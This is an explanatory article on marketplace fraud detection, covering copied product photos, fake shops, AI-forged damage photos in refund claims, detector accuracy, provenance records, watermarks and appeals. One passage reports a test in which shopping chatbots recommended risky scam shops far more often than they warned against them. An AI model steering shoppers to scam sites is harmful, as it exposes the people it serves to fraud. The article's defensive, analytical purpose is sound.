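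Cropping or mirroring a picture can change many of these answers. An embedding usually changes less, but two separate photographs of the same white mug may also have nearly identical embeddings. A marketplace can therefore use embeddings to find likely copies and then try to align the pictures. Software matches small details, such as the corner of a label or the edge of a shadow, and checks whether a single combination of shifting, turning and resizing lines them all up. Separate photographs of the mug rarely align this well.

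Even when two listings definitely use the same photograph, it may not be stolen, because brands often give their photographs to resellers. To identify theft, the marketplace needs a record of who may use the picture. The date of the first upload is only a clue, since the photographer may have published the picture elsewhere and joined the marketplace after the thief.

### One product under many names

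The Associated Press (2026) examined two online shops, Melia & Co and Olivia Westwood Boutique. One claimed to be a knitter's small studio that was closing, and the other claimed to be a family business founded in 1972. Both sold many of the same sweaters, using identical stock photographs. Comparing product photographs across shops would link the two despite their different names and stories.

When sellers take their own photographs, the marketplace has to recognise the product itself. An encoder built for image search may be poorly suited to this. Liu and colleagues at Shopee trained theirs on pairs of images, matching each customer's search photograph with a product the customer then clicked. About 45% of the pairs showed the same product and 50% showed products that were only similar. These pairs work for search, where a similar sweater is a useful result, but they teach the model to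 place lookalikes close together.

Comparing each listing's picture with its text catches sellers who use an attractive photograph of a different product. The text also contains details that a photograph may not show, such as a model number or whether a bottle holds 50 or 100 millilitres. But a counterfeiter who copies both the picture and the text will pass the comparison.

According to SiliconANGLE (2024), fraudsters used language models to reword descriptions copied from sites such as Amazon so that checks for duplicate text would miss them. Text embeddings can still match a reworded description to the original, but they will also match descriptions that two honest sellers wrote separately for the same product.

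Grouping the matches can introduce further errors. Suppose a marketplace treats a similarity of 0.95 as a match. A 300 ml mug matches a 330 ml mug at 0.96, and the 330 ml mug matches a 360 ml mug at 0.96, but the 300 ml and 360 ml mugs score only 0.91. If one match is enough to join a group, all three are grouped as one product. Requiring every pair in a group to match avoids this but splits some genuine groups.

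### Why one error in a million is too many

Suppose a marketplace has 100 million listings, and its search produces one false match per million comparisons. Comparing a new listing with all the existing ones then produces about 100 false matches.

If a million new listings arrive each day, the search returns 100 million false matches a day. If 1% of those listings use a stolen photograph and the search always finds the original, it also returns 10,000 true matches, or one for every 10,000 false ones. The table shows the effect of a second check that keeps 90% of the true matches.

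| Share of false matches that pass the second check | False matches left per day | Share of remaining matches that are true |
|---|---|---|
| All (no second check) | 100,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

A check that rejects 99% of false matches is almost useless here. For nine in ten of the remaining matches to be true, the check can let through only one false match in 100,000. This accuracy is also hard to prove. Even rejecting 300,000 false matches in a row would show only that the check's error rate is probably below 1 in 100,000.

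The second check must also use different evidence from the first. False matches are more common for some products than others, because a plain black phone case may have thousands of lookalikes and a hand-painted vase none. Another general-purpose encoder would probably confuse the same phone cases, but aligning the pictures might tell them apart.

Comparing each listing only with others in its category saves computation, but it cuts false matches by less than it cuts comparisons, because most lookalikes are in the same category. A thief could also avoid the check by choosing the wrong category.

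### Price, seller and brand records

Once the marketplace knows that a listing shows a brand's product, it needs evidence from outside the picture to judge whether the item is genuine. Suppose 2 in 100 such listings are counterfeit, so the odds are 2 to 98. If prices below half the usual level are 10 times as common among counterfeits, such a price raises the odds to 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. If the seller's account is also new, and new accounts are 5 times as common among counterfeiters, the odds rise to 100 to 98, a probability of 51%.

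This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent. New sellers may charge less to attract their first customers, in which case multiplying the odds exaggerates the evidence. Even at 51%, about half of the removals would be mistakes, so the marketplace should ask for proof or check the brand's records before removing a listing.

Amazon's *Brand Protection Report* (2025) describes a system that uses multimodal language models to examine a listing's text, pictures and pricing patterns together. Amazon also lets brands put a unique code on each unit of a product and checks the code before shipping. Amazon says 88,000 brands had joined this programme and more than 2.5 billion units had been verified.

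A unit code can help establish whether a product is genuine, which embeddings cannot do, because the code identifies the physical item rather than its photograph. However, it covers only products that the brand has enrolled, and a counterfeiter can copy a printed code as easily as a picture, so the system has to detect when the same code appears on two units.

### Amazon's own results

Manchester (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, gives figures from Amazon's following report. Amazon itself reported all the numbers in this table.

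| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected infringing listings blocked before a brand reported them | More than 99% | 99.9% |
| Counterfeit products seized | More than 15 million | More than 15 million |
| "Bad actors" pursued since 2020 | More than 24,000 | More than 32,000 |

The first row gives the listings Amazon blocked as a share of all listings that Amazon blocked or brands reported. This is not the share of counterfeits that Amazon catches, because it leaves out counterfeits that nobody notices and can rise when Amazon blocks honest listings. If Amazon blocks 9,900 listings and brands report another 100, the share is 99%. If Amazon blocks 99,900 and brands still report 100, the share rises to 99.9%, even if all the extra blocked listings were honest.

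The number of complaints from brands is more informative. Amazon says that valid infringement notices fell by about 35% between 2020 and 2024, even though the number of products on sale grew. That suggests improvement, although Amazon also lets more than 35,000 brands remove suspected counterfeits themselves, which may have replaced some of the notices.

Amazon also describes an early warning system that blocked infringing listings of a popular new product eight days before the brand shared its intellectual property with Amazon. Amazon chose to publicise this single case, so it doesn't show how often such early blocks are right.

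Buying and examining products would measure what these figures leave out. The US Government Accountability Office bought 47 items from third-party sellers on popular shopping sites for an investigation published in 2018, and 20 were counterfeit. The purchases were not a random sample and are now old, so they can't show how common counterfeits are today. A marketplace could repeat this every year with randomly chosen listings and ask the brands to inspect what arrives.

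### Fake shops with generated owners

Fraudsters can also open their own shops, where a marketplace's checks don't apply. *Visual investigation* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) found dozens of shops that used AI-generated pictures and videos to pose as struggling craftsmen or small businesses. George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps all claimed their owner was retiring after decades in the trade. One customer who bought "handmade" hats from such a site learned they were coming from mainland China and was disappointed with their quality.

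Searching for copied photographs is less useful when the pictures are generated, because each fake shop can have an owner whose face appears nowhere else. A fraudster can also use a model to redraw a stolen product photograph with a new background, so that it no longer lines up with the original. But fraudsters often reuse other material. ABC News found four videos in which different men, apparently in the same garage, spoke the same script. An advertising platform could look for repeated scripts and backgrounds without deciding whether a video is AI-generated.

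The age of a shop's web domain can also help identify fake listings. Both sweater shops claimed a long history, but their domains dated from that November. A recent domain is weak evidence by itself, since honest new shops have one too, but it is stronger evidence when the shop claims to be 50 years old.

Shopping assistants can send customers to these sites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test by the company Podqi that covered about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When a risky shop appeared, the chatbot recommended it in 57% of answers and warned against it in 9%. Some questions asked for a brand's regional websites, and these questions seemed to bring up risky shops more often, so the rates for ordinary shopping questions may be lower.

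### Reported losses and vendors' estimates

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints from the public and separately lists those that mention AI.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Losses | Losses mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | 56,478 | 609 | $503.4 million | $3.7 million |
| Counterfeits and other intellectual property | 2,386 | 63 | $26.7 million | $10.1 million |

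Only about 1% of the complaints in the first row mention AI. The true share is probably higher, because buyers may not realise that a shop's photographs were generated. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams. In the second row, the 63 complaints that mention AI average about $160,000 each, so they are unlikely to come mainly from shoppers who bought items such as fake handbags.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, put reported losses to scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion in 2025. Shopping scams were the most common type, making up more than 40% of reports with a loss, but investment scams took the most money, at $1.1 billion. Romance scams took $298 million, which leaves about $0.7 billion for shopping and all other scams. Most shopping victims said their order never arrived. Others received counterfeits or something very different from the advertisement.

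Purchase scams cost bank customers in Britain £118.1 million in 2025, up 20%, according to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, which cites the banking body UK Finance. These scams made up 71% of cases in which fraudsters tricked people into sending a payment, but only about 20% of the losses. The average loss was roughly £670.

These official figures show that shopping fraud is widespread, but not how much of it depends on AI. Companies that sell protection publish more dramatic numbers. *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (CyberSec24, 2026) cites a survey by Malwarebytes, an antivirus company, in which 28% of consumers said they had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the past year. Respondents had to judge whether AI was involved. *Holiday shoppers beware! AI online shopping scams are on the rise* (Ozebek, 2025) repeats an estimate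 from NordVPN, which sells private internet connections, that the creation of fake shopping sites had risen by 250%. Without the starting number, we can't tell how many sites or victims that represents.

### How copiers can use the search

A fraudster can use a marketplace's image search to find attractive pictures to steal, or to find a cheap lookalike to send to people who order the original. They can also test whether an altered copy of a stolen photograph is likely to be detected, by cropping or redrawing the photograph, uploading it to the search and checking whether the original appears in the results. If the original doesn't appear, the marketplace's copy detection may also miss the altered copy, particularly if both systems use the same encoder.

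Closing the search to the public would also stop photographers and brands from finding copies of their own work. A marketplace can instead use a separate model for copy detection and limit how many searches a new account can make. It can also avoid telling a rejected seller exactly which edit would have passed.

### When the accused seller is honest

A fake copy of a shop can harm the original even if no marketplace makes a mistake. Deanna Newman, who owns the Canadian jewellery retailer C'est La Vie, told the Associated Press that several fake sites had taken her shop's name. Angry customers of those sites left her poor reviews, which hurt her sales. A system that assumes the shop with more complaints is the fake could remove the real one.

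Competitors can also make false accusations. Amazon automatically checks infringement notices on submission, partly to stop people from using them against rivals. Letting brands remove listings directly gets counterfeits taken down faster but gives brands more power over honest resellers, so marketplaces should check how often those removals are wrong.

How a seller can appeal depends on the accusation. Under US copyright law, a seller accused of stealing a photograph can send a counter-notice. The marketplace then normally restores the listing within 10 to 14 business days, unless the accuser goes to court. This procedure doesn't cover trademarks, so a seller accused of counterfeiting depends mainly on the marketplace's own rules and may have to produce supplier invoices. Someone selling a used handbag may not have any. Counterfeiters can buy forged invoices, and Amazon says it has pursued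 people who provide them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives sellers broader rights on all but the smallest platforms. A platform must explain why it removed a listing and accept complaints for at least six months. It cannot leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

Successful appeals undercount wrongful removals because many sellers don't appeal. Suppose a marketplace removes 10,000 listings, 2,000 of them wrongly, and only a quarter of the wronged sellers appeal. Even if all 500 appeals succeed, counting them gives an error rate of 5%, when the real rate is 20%. A marketplace can get a better estimate by having people investigate a random sample of all removed listings, appealed or not.

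## Judging photographs sent in as proof

Buyers can also deceive shops with pictures. When a product arrives damaged, many shops ask only for a photograph before refunding the customer, who keeps the item. Practical Ecommerce explains that shipping, handling and inspecting a return can cost more than the goods are worth. These refunds depend on the photograph being genuine, but an image generator can now add a crack to a picture of an intact mug in seconds.

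### Forged damage

央视新闻's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, describes a court case from Hengshan County in Hunan province. A man surnamed Tan placed more than 100 orders for durians, cherries and other expensive fruit in four months. He used AI editing software to make the fruit look rotten, claimed refunds without returning it, and resold it cheaply. Police found 75 phones at his home. Appraisers valued the 60 durians and five boxes of cherries he obtained at more than 16,000 yuan, or a little over $2,000. The court sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. Without his earlier fraud conviction, he would have faced six to nine months, possibly suspended.

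Some forgeries are easier to recognise. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles pizzeria caught a customer who had sent an AI-generated picture of a burnt pizza. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) describes a photograph of spilled drinks that a customer sent to the café Taho Avenue. The cups and lids were the wrong shape, the writing on the sleeves didn't match the café's, and the drinks seemed to contain sago instead of the boba the customer had ordered. A forger who started from a photograph of the real order would avoid such mistakes.

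*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 29 people who sell on Chinese platforms or handle disputes there. The interviewees described faked images of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and phone cases snapped in half. Some buyers also forged chat records in which the seller seemed to agree to a refund. Others received an early refund, posted the goods back, and immediately had the courier reroute the parcel to them. The interviews explain the methods but can't show how common they are.

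In TechRadar's *AI image tools*, an opinion piece, the marketing chief of Forter, which sells fraud prevention, claims that the company stopped a $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025 that used AI-altered pictures of damage. The article also cites a survey in which 57% of merchants reported rising refund and policy abuse. That figure covers all kinds of abuse, so it doesn't measure fraud with generated pictures.

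### Why similarity to the text does not help

A shop might try to compare the photograph with the buyer's complaint, as a platform does to flag posts whose images and text don't match. Suppose the first number in an embedding measures how much a picture shows a mug, and the second how much it shows damage. The text "broken mug" then has the embedding (1, 1).

| Photograph | Embedding | Cosine similarity to "broken mug" |
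|---|---|---|
| Mug in pieces, genuine | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Mug in pieces, forged | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Mug with a hairline crack, genuine | (1, 0.2) | 0.83 |
| Intact mug | (1, 0) | 0.71 |

The forger makes the picture match the text, as with altered news pictures. With a cut-off of 0.9, the system would accept the forgery and reject the honest buyer with the hairline crack. The comparison can only catch someone who sends a picture of the wrong thing.

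### How detectors recognise generated pictures

Detectors of AI-generated images look for traces of the generator in the picture and don't use the claim that came with it. Many generators build a small, compressed version of a picture and then expand it, which can leave faint regular patterns in the fine detail. Some detectors measure these patterns. Others pass the picture through a generator and measure how closely the output matches the original, since a generator should reproduce generated pictures more exactly than photographs.

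A third approach uses CLIP. The developer keeps CLIP's image encoder unchanged, computes embeddings for many real and generated pictures, and trains a small classifier to separate them:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-(*w* · *e* + *b*)))

Here *e* is the picture's embedding, and training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. If *e* is (2, 1), *w* is (1.5, -1) and *b* is -1, the sum is 3 - 1 - 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. UnivFD, a 2023 detector, works this way. The hope is that a broadly trained encoder will depend less on the traits of one generator's pictures than a network trained on those pictures alone.

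CLIP's final embedding mainly represents what a picture shows, which is the same whether a photograph of a mug is real or forged. RINE, a later detector, therefore also uses features from CLIP's earlier layers, which keep more of the fine detail. When Skoularikis and colleagues tested a version of RINE with a newer encoder on AI-generated pictures they had collected from X and Reddit, it flagged 82% of them. They didn't measure how many genuine photographs it would flag, so we can't tell from this result whether a shop could rely on it.

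### Accuracy on new generators and processed photographs

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on pictures from 42 generators. They made each generated picture from a description of a real photograph, so that a detector couldn't use the subject to tell real from generated. For the hardest part of the test, they chose real and generated pictures with closely matching content and quality. They then applied one to five changes, such as compression, blur, noise or cropping, to copies of the pictures.

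The table gives AUROC scores, where 50% is no better than guessing. GenImage is an older test collection. UnivFD and RINE use CLIP, while SPAI uses patterns in an image's fine detail.

| Detector | GenImage | Hard pictures | Hard pictures, processed | Hard pictures, after training on REALIS | The same, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 80.1% | 44.0% | 42.2% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| RINE | 97.3% | 54.7% | 44.3% | 85.1% | 63.4% |
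| SPAI | 85.4% | 73.7% | 54.1% | 82.7% | 59.4% |

RINE was nearly perfect on the older collection, but on the processed pictures it gave genuine photographs higher scores than generated ones more often than not. Training on recent pictures helped all three detectors, and UnivFD kept the most accuracy after processing. But the same training lowered UnivFD's AUROC on another collection, WildFake, from 80.8% to 55.0%, so a shop can't assume that a detector trained once will work everywhere.

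Processing also made detectors flag more genuine photographs, which is the worse mistake in the refund example below. Asking a multimodal language model whether a picture was generated worked no better. The median AUROC of 18 open models was 62.5% on unprocessed pictures and 53.8% on processed ones. Commercial models may do better, but they were not tested in this comparison.

These conditions are harsher than an ordinary upload, since a picture could go through five changes, some of them deliberate attacks. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a milder test, with one change at a time. Heavy JPEG compression lowered UnivFD's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 64.8%, but it lowered that of the paper's own method, CuRe, only from 92.8% to 90.4%, so compression need not ruin a detector. When the pictures were shrunk to half size, UnivFD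 scored 71.2% and CuRe 92.2%. Still, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), which presents a competition on this problem, calls poor resistance to everyday processing a persistent limitation of existing detectors.

Which dataset a detector is trained on can matter more than how many generators the dataset covers. *SSAFE* (2026) compares detectors built on frozen encoders after training on four datasets. It tests them on recent smartphone and web photographs and on generated pictures, including some from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.

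| Training data | Pictures | Generation methods | GPT-Image-1 pictures caught | Genuine photographs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| OpenFake | 50,000 | 35 | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| Universal | 50,000 | 28 | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 94.2% | 98.3% |

A vendor could advertise the OpenFake version as catching every GPT-Image-1 picture, even though it would also flag about 70% of honest customers' photographs. The curated set gave the best results with the fewest pictures, but its developers also built the test. A buyer should ask for the false alarm rate on photographs from real refund claims, which are often blurred, badly lit and compressed.

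### Partly edited photographs

All three sets of results above concern pictures generated from scratch. A refund forger may only need to change a small part of a real photograph, and that kind of edit can be harder to detect.

Suppose a detector divides a photograph into 256 patches, scores each real patch 0.1 and each generated patch 0.9, and averages the scores. A fully generated picture scores 0.9. If a forged crack covers eight patches of an otherwise real photograph, the average is (8 × 0.9 + 248 × 0.1) / 256 = 0.125, barely above the 0.1 of an untouched photograph.

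If the detector used the highest patch score instead of the average, each genuine photograph would have 256 chances to cause a false alarm. Even if only one genuine patch in 1,000 looked generated, and the patches were independent, about 23% of genuine photographs would contain at least one such patch.

Some editing tools regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged, and this may leave traces throughout it. But an honest buyer may use a similar tool to brighten a dark photograph. A detector could then correctly identify that AI processed the picture without helping to decide whether the mug is broken.

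### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data that describes how someone made and edited a picture. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A record works in three steps:

1. The camera or image generator writes down facts such as the device, the time and any edits, and computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the file's image data changes.
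2. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key.
3. The recipient's software recomputes the hash and uses a public certificate to check the signature.

If the record is valid and names an image generator, this is strong evidence that the picture is not an ordinary photograph. A valid record from a camera is weaker support for the buyer's claim, because a camera can also photograph a forged picture on a screen or somebody else's broken mug.

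A missing record means very little. Many phones don't create one, screenshots don't keep it, and uploading often removes it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. There seems to be no published figure for how often the record survives when buyers upload pictures to refund forms. Wang Jialin, a lawyer interviewed in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, says platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy the original information (肖, 2026, *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*).

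A marketplace can solve part of this problem because it controls its own upload form. It can check the record before compressing the picture and keep the original file in case of a dispute. The sellers and platform workers in Zhang and colleagues' study check Exif data, which lists the device and time. A marketplace should not trust this data as much as the record, because cameras usually don't sign it and anyone can edit it.

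### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, so it can survive the loss of the file's attached data. A simple version adds 1 to half of a picture's 150,000 pixel values and subtracts 1 from the others, following a secret pattern. The detector adds up the values in the first group and subtracts the values in the second. For an unmarked photograph of ordinary contrast, the result usually lies within 50,000 of zero. The watermark raises the result by 150,000 without visibly changing any pixel.

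Resizing or rotating a picture moves its pixels out of line with the watermark's pattern. Google's SynthID and similar systems therefore train one network to add a signal and another to find it, and include such changes in the training. Whether a watermark survives depends on the watermark and on what happens to the picture, so one system's survival rate doesn't apply to another. A forger can also remove a watermark by adding noise to the picture and then removing the noise with an image generator, the same treatment that cleans adversarial images.

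Each watermark needs its own detector, and people who run an open model on their own computer can usually turn the watermark off. Like a provenance record, a watermark is useful when the shop finds one, but its absence is almost no evidence either way.

### Labelling duties in China and the EU

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. Companies that offer image generators must put a visible label on generated pictures and a hidden one in the file data. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and mark the picture accordingly. The measures forbid maliciously removing or falsifying labels. A user can ask for a picture without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

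These rules give investigators something to trace, but they didn't prevent the Hengshan fraud. The platform reported Tan to the police in January 2026, so many of his orders probably came after the rules took effect. The rules mainly address content that users publish, so it is unclear whether the platforms' duties cover a picture that a buyer sends privately in a refund claim.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of image generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the picture are exempt, but adding a crack to a mug changes what the picture means. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so a shop would need to check the current text before assuming that an older tool marks its pictures.

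The Act also requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that they did so. Its definition of a deepfake includes realistic false pictures of objects, so a fake photo of a broken mug could qualify. But the duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so it may not apply to a customer who makes a single false claim. Such a claim can still be fraud under ordinary criminal law, as one was in Hengshan.

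### The order of checks

Checks that cost little and produce evidence a person can explain should come first.

1. **Look for a reused photograph.** Search earlier claims and the web for copies. One seller told Zhang and colleagues about a single forged picture that someone had used to claim money from four shops. This search can't find a new forgery.
2. **Compare the photograph with the item sent.** Check the model, colour, packaging and any serial number, as the Dubai café did. A photograph or video from before shipping helps if the item has distinctive marks. A clothing seller can also judge whether a seam could tear that way.
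3. **Read the original file.** Look for a provenance record or watermark that identifies an image generator.
4. **Run a detector.** Treat its score as one piece of evidence, and don't use it to refuse a claim by itself.
5. **Check the account's history.** Frequent claims or many linked accounts matter more than one unusual photograph. A new account is weak evidence, because every honest customer starts with one.
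6. **Ask for more proof.** Request a video from several angles, or offer to pay for the return.
7. **Let a person decide.** The reviewer should see all the evidence, give the buyer a reason and allow an appeal.

Small claims don't justify all seven steps. One platform worker said claims of up to 20 yuan, about $3, were usually approved directly. But a fraudster can make many small claims, so the platform should add them up across accounts and shops.

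Videos will probably become less useful as proof. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees ask for several angles because image generators struggle to keep an object consistent between views, but newer generators do this better. Honest buyers may also be unable to provide a video, for instance because they have thrown away the broken glass. Most customers declined one seller's requests for live unboxing videos, so a refusal is weak evidence of fraud.

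A return gives the shop the object itself, which it should inspect before paying, since some buyers have intercepted the parcel or sent back a different product. For cheap goods, the shop could request returns at random. If it asked for a return on one claim in 20, a person making 100 claims would have a 99.4% chance of being asked at least once. The rule wouldn't suit claims for rotten fruit, and nobody in these studies tested it.

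### When to refuse a refund

Suppose a wrongful refund costs the shop $20, and a wrongful refusal costs it $60 in complaints and lost custom. If *p* is the probability that the photograph is forged, then

expected cost of refunding = *p* × $20

expected cost of refusing = (1 - *p*) × $60

Refusing is cheaper only when *p* × 20 is greater than (1 - *p*) × 60, that is, when *p* is above 60 / (20 + 60) = 75%.

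| Probability of forgery | Expected cost of refunding | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | $5.80 | $42.60 |
| 60% | $12.00 | $24.00 |
| 75% | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 90% | $18.00 | $6.00 |

If the shop can only refund or refuse, it should still refund when the probability of forgery is 60%, even though the photograph is more likely forged than genuine. If it can also ask for the item back, and a return costs $4 and settles the question, a return is cheaper than refunding when the probability is above 20% and cheaper than refusing when it is below about 93%. The shop should then refuse outright only above about 93%.

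A photograph with a detector score of 0.9 may be much less than 90% likely to be forged. Detectors are often trained on collections in which about half the pictures are generated, while forged photographs may be rare among refund claims. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims contain a forged photograph, and the detector scores 60% of forged photographs and 3% of genuine ones above 0.9. It then flags 120 forged photographs and 294 genuine ones, so the probability that a flagged photograph is forged is 120 / 414 = 29%. The shop should pay the refund unless it has other evidence of forgery.

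Suppose the account also has a pattern of claims that is five times as common among forgers. If this clue is independent of the score, the odds rise from 120:294 to 600:294, a probability of 67%, which is still below the threshold. A cup with the wrong branding, if four times as common in forged claims, would raise the probability further, to 89%.

A detector's score also means different things for different generators. Gushchin and colleagues found that one detector had an AUROC of about 92% on pictures from a version of the FLUX generator, but caught only 35% of them at its default cut-off of 0.5. The detector usually scored generated pictures higher than real ones, but it scored most pictures of both kinds below 0.5.

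To turn scores into probabilities, a shop has to investigate a random sample of its own claims, group them by score and count the forgeries in each group. If 29 of 100 claims with scores above 0.9 are forged, the true share is probably between 20% and 38%. Counting only claims that staff found suspicious would exaggerate that share. The shop needs to repeat the count when it changes the detector, the upload form or the way it compresses pictures, or when forgers move to a new generator.

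### Sellers without proof and buyers without a hearing

Sellers complain that platforms believe the buyer. 肖 describes a clothing seller who agreed to a refund if the buyer cut up an unwanted garment. In the buyer's photograph, the cut was a neat zigzag and the garment's bow and pattern had disappeared. When the seller pointed this out, the buyer withdrew the request but applied again the next day. The platform paid despite the seller's objection.

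Even a seller who keeps careful records may be unable to prove a forgery. China Daily (2025) reports that a fruit seller in Jiaxing filmed every parcel before delivery and still faced suspected AI refund claims for three months. The film can show that the fruit was sound when it left, but not when it arrived. The time spent contesting a claim can also be worth more than the refund. A porcelain seller who disputed one forged photograph spent so long getting a packing video, consulting the police and contacting the platform that the shop added no new products for several days. Other sellers pay because the buyer threatens a bad review.

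Stricter rules can hurt innocent people. During the Hengshan fraud, several platforms marked the whole county as high-risk. A police officer told 央视新闻 that sellers stopped sending durians and cherries to anyone there. A detector with a 3% false alarm rate would affect fewer people, but an honest buyer who is automatically refused has the same problem as the sellers, because it is hard to prove that a photograph is real.

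The forger can also be the business or host. According to *AI can create fake rental damage*, a press release from SAS, which sells fraud detection, Airbnb apologised to a guest who was falsely accused of causing thousands of pounds' worth of damage. She says the photographs used against her were digitally manipulated. Platforms should therefore apply the same checks to both sides' pictures.

Song Jian, a judge in Beijing, argues that platforms should send high-risk orders to human reviewers and give sellers a way to present evidence. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor in Beijing, suggests letting software handle ordinary small claims and having people review claims from frequent claimants, from new accounts and on large orders. Delays under this plan would frustrate an honest first-time customer more than a fraudster with 75 phones. Offering a prepaid return during the review would let that customer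 get the money back without having to prove that the photograph is genuine.
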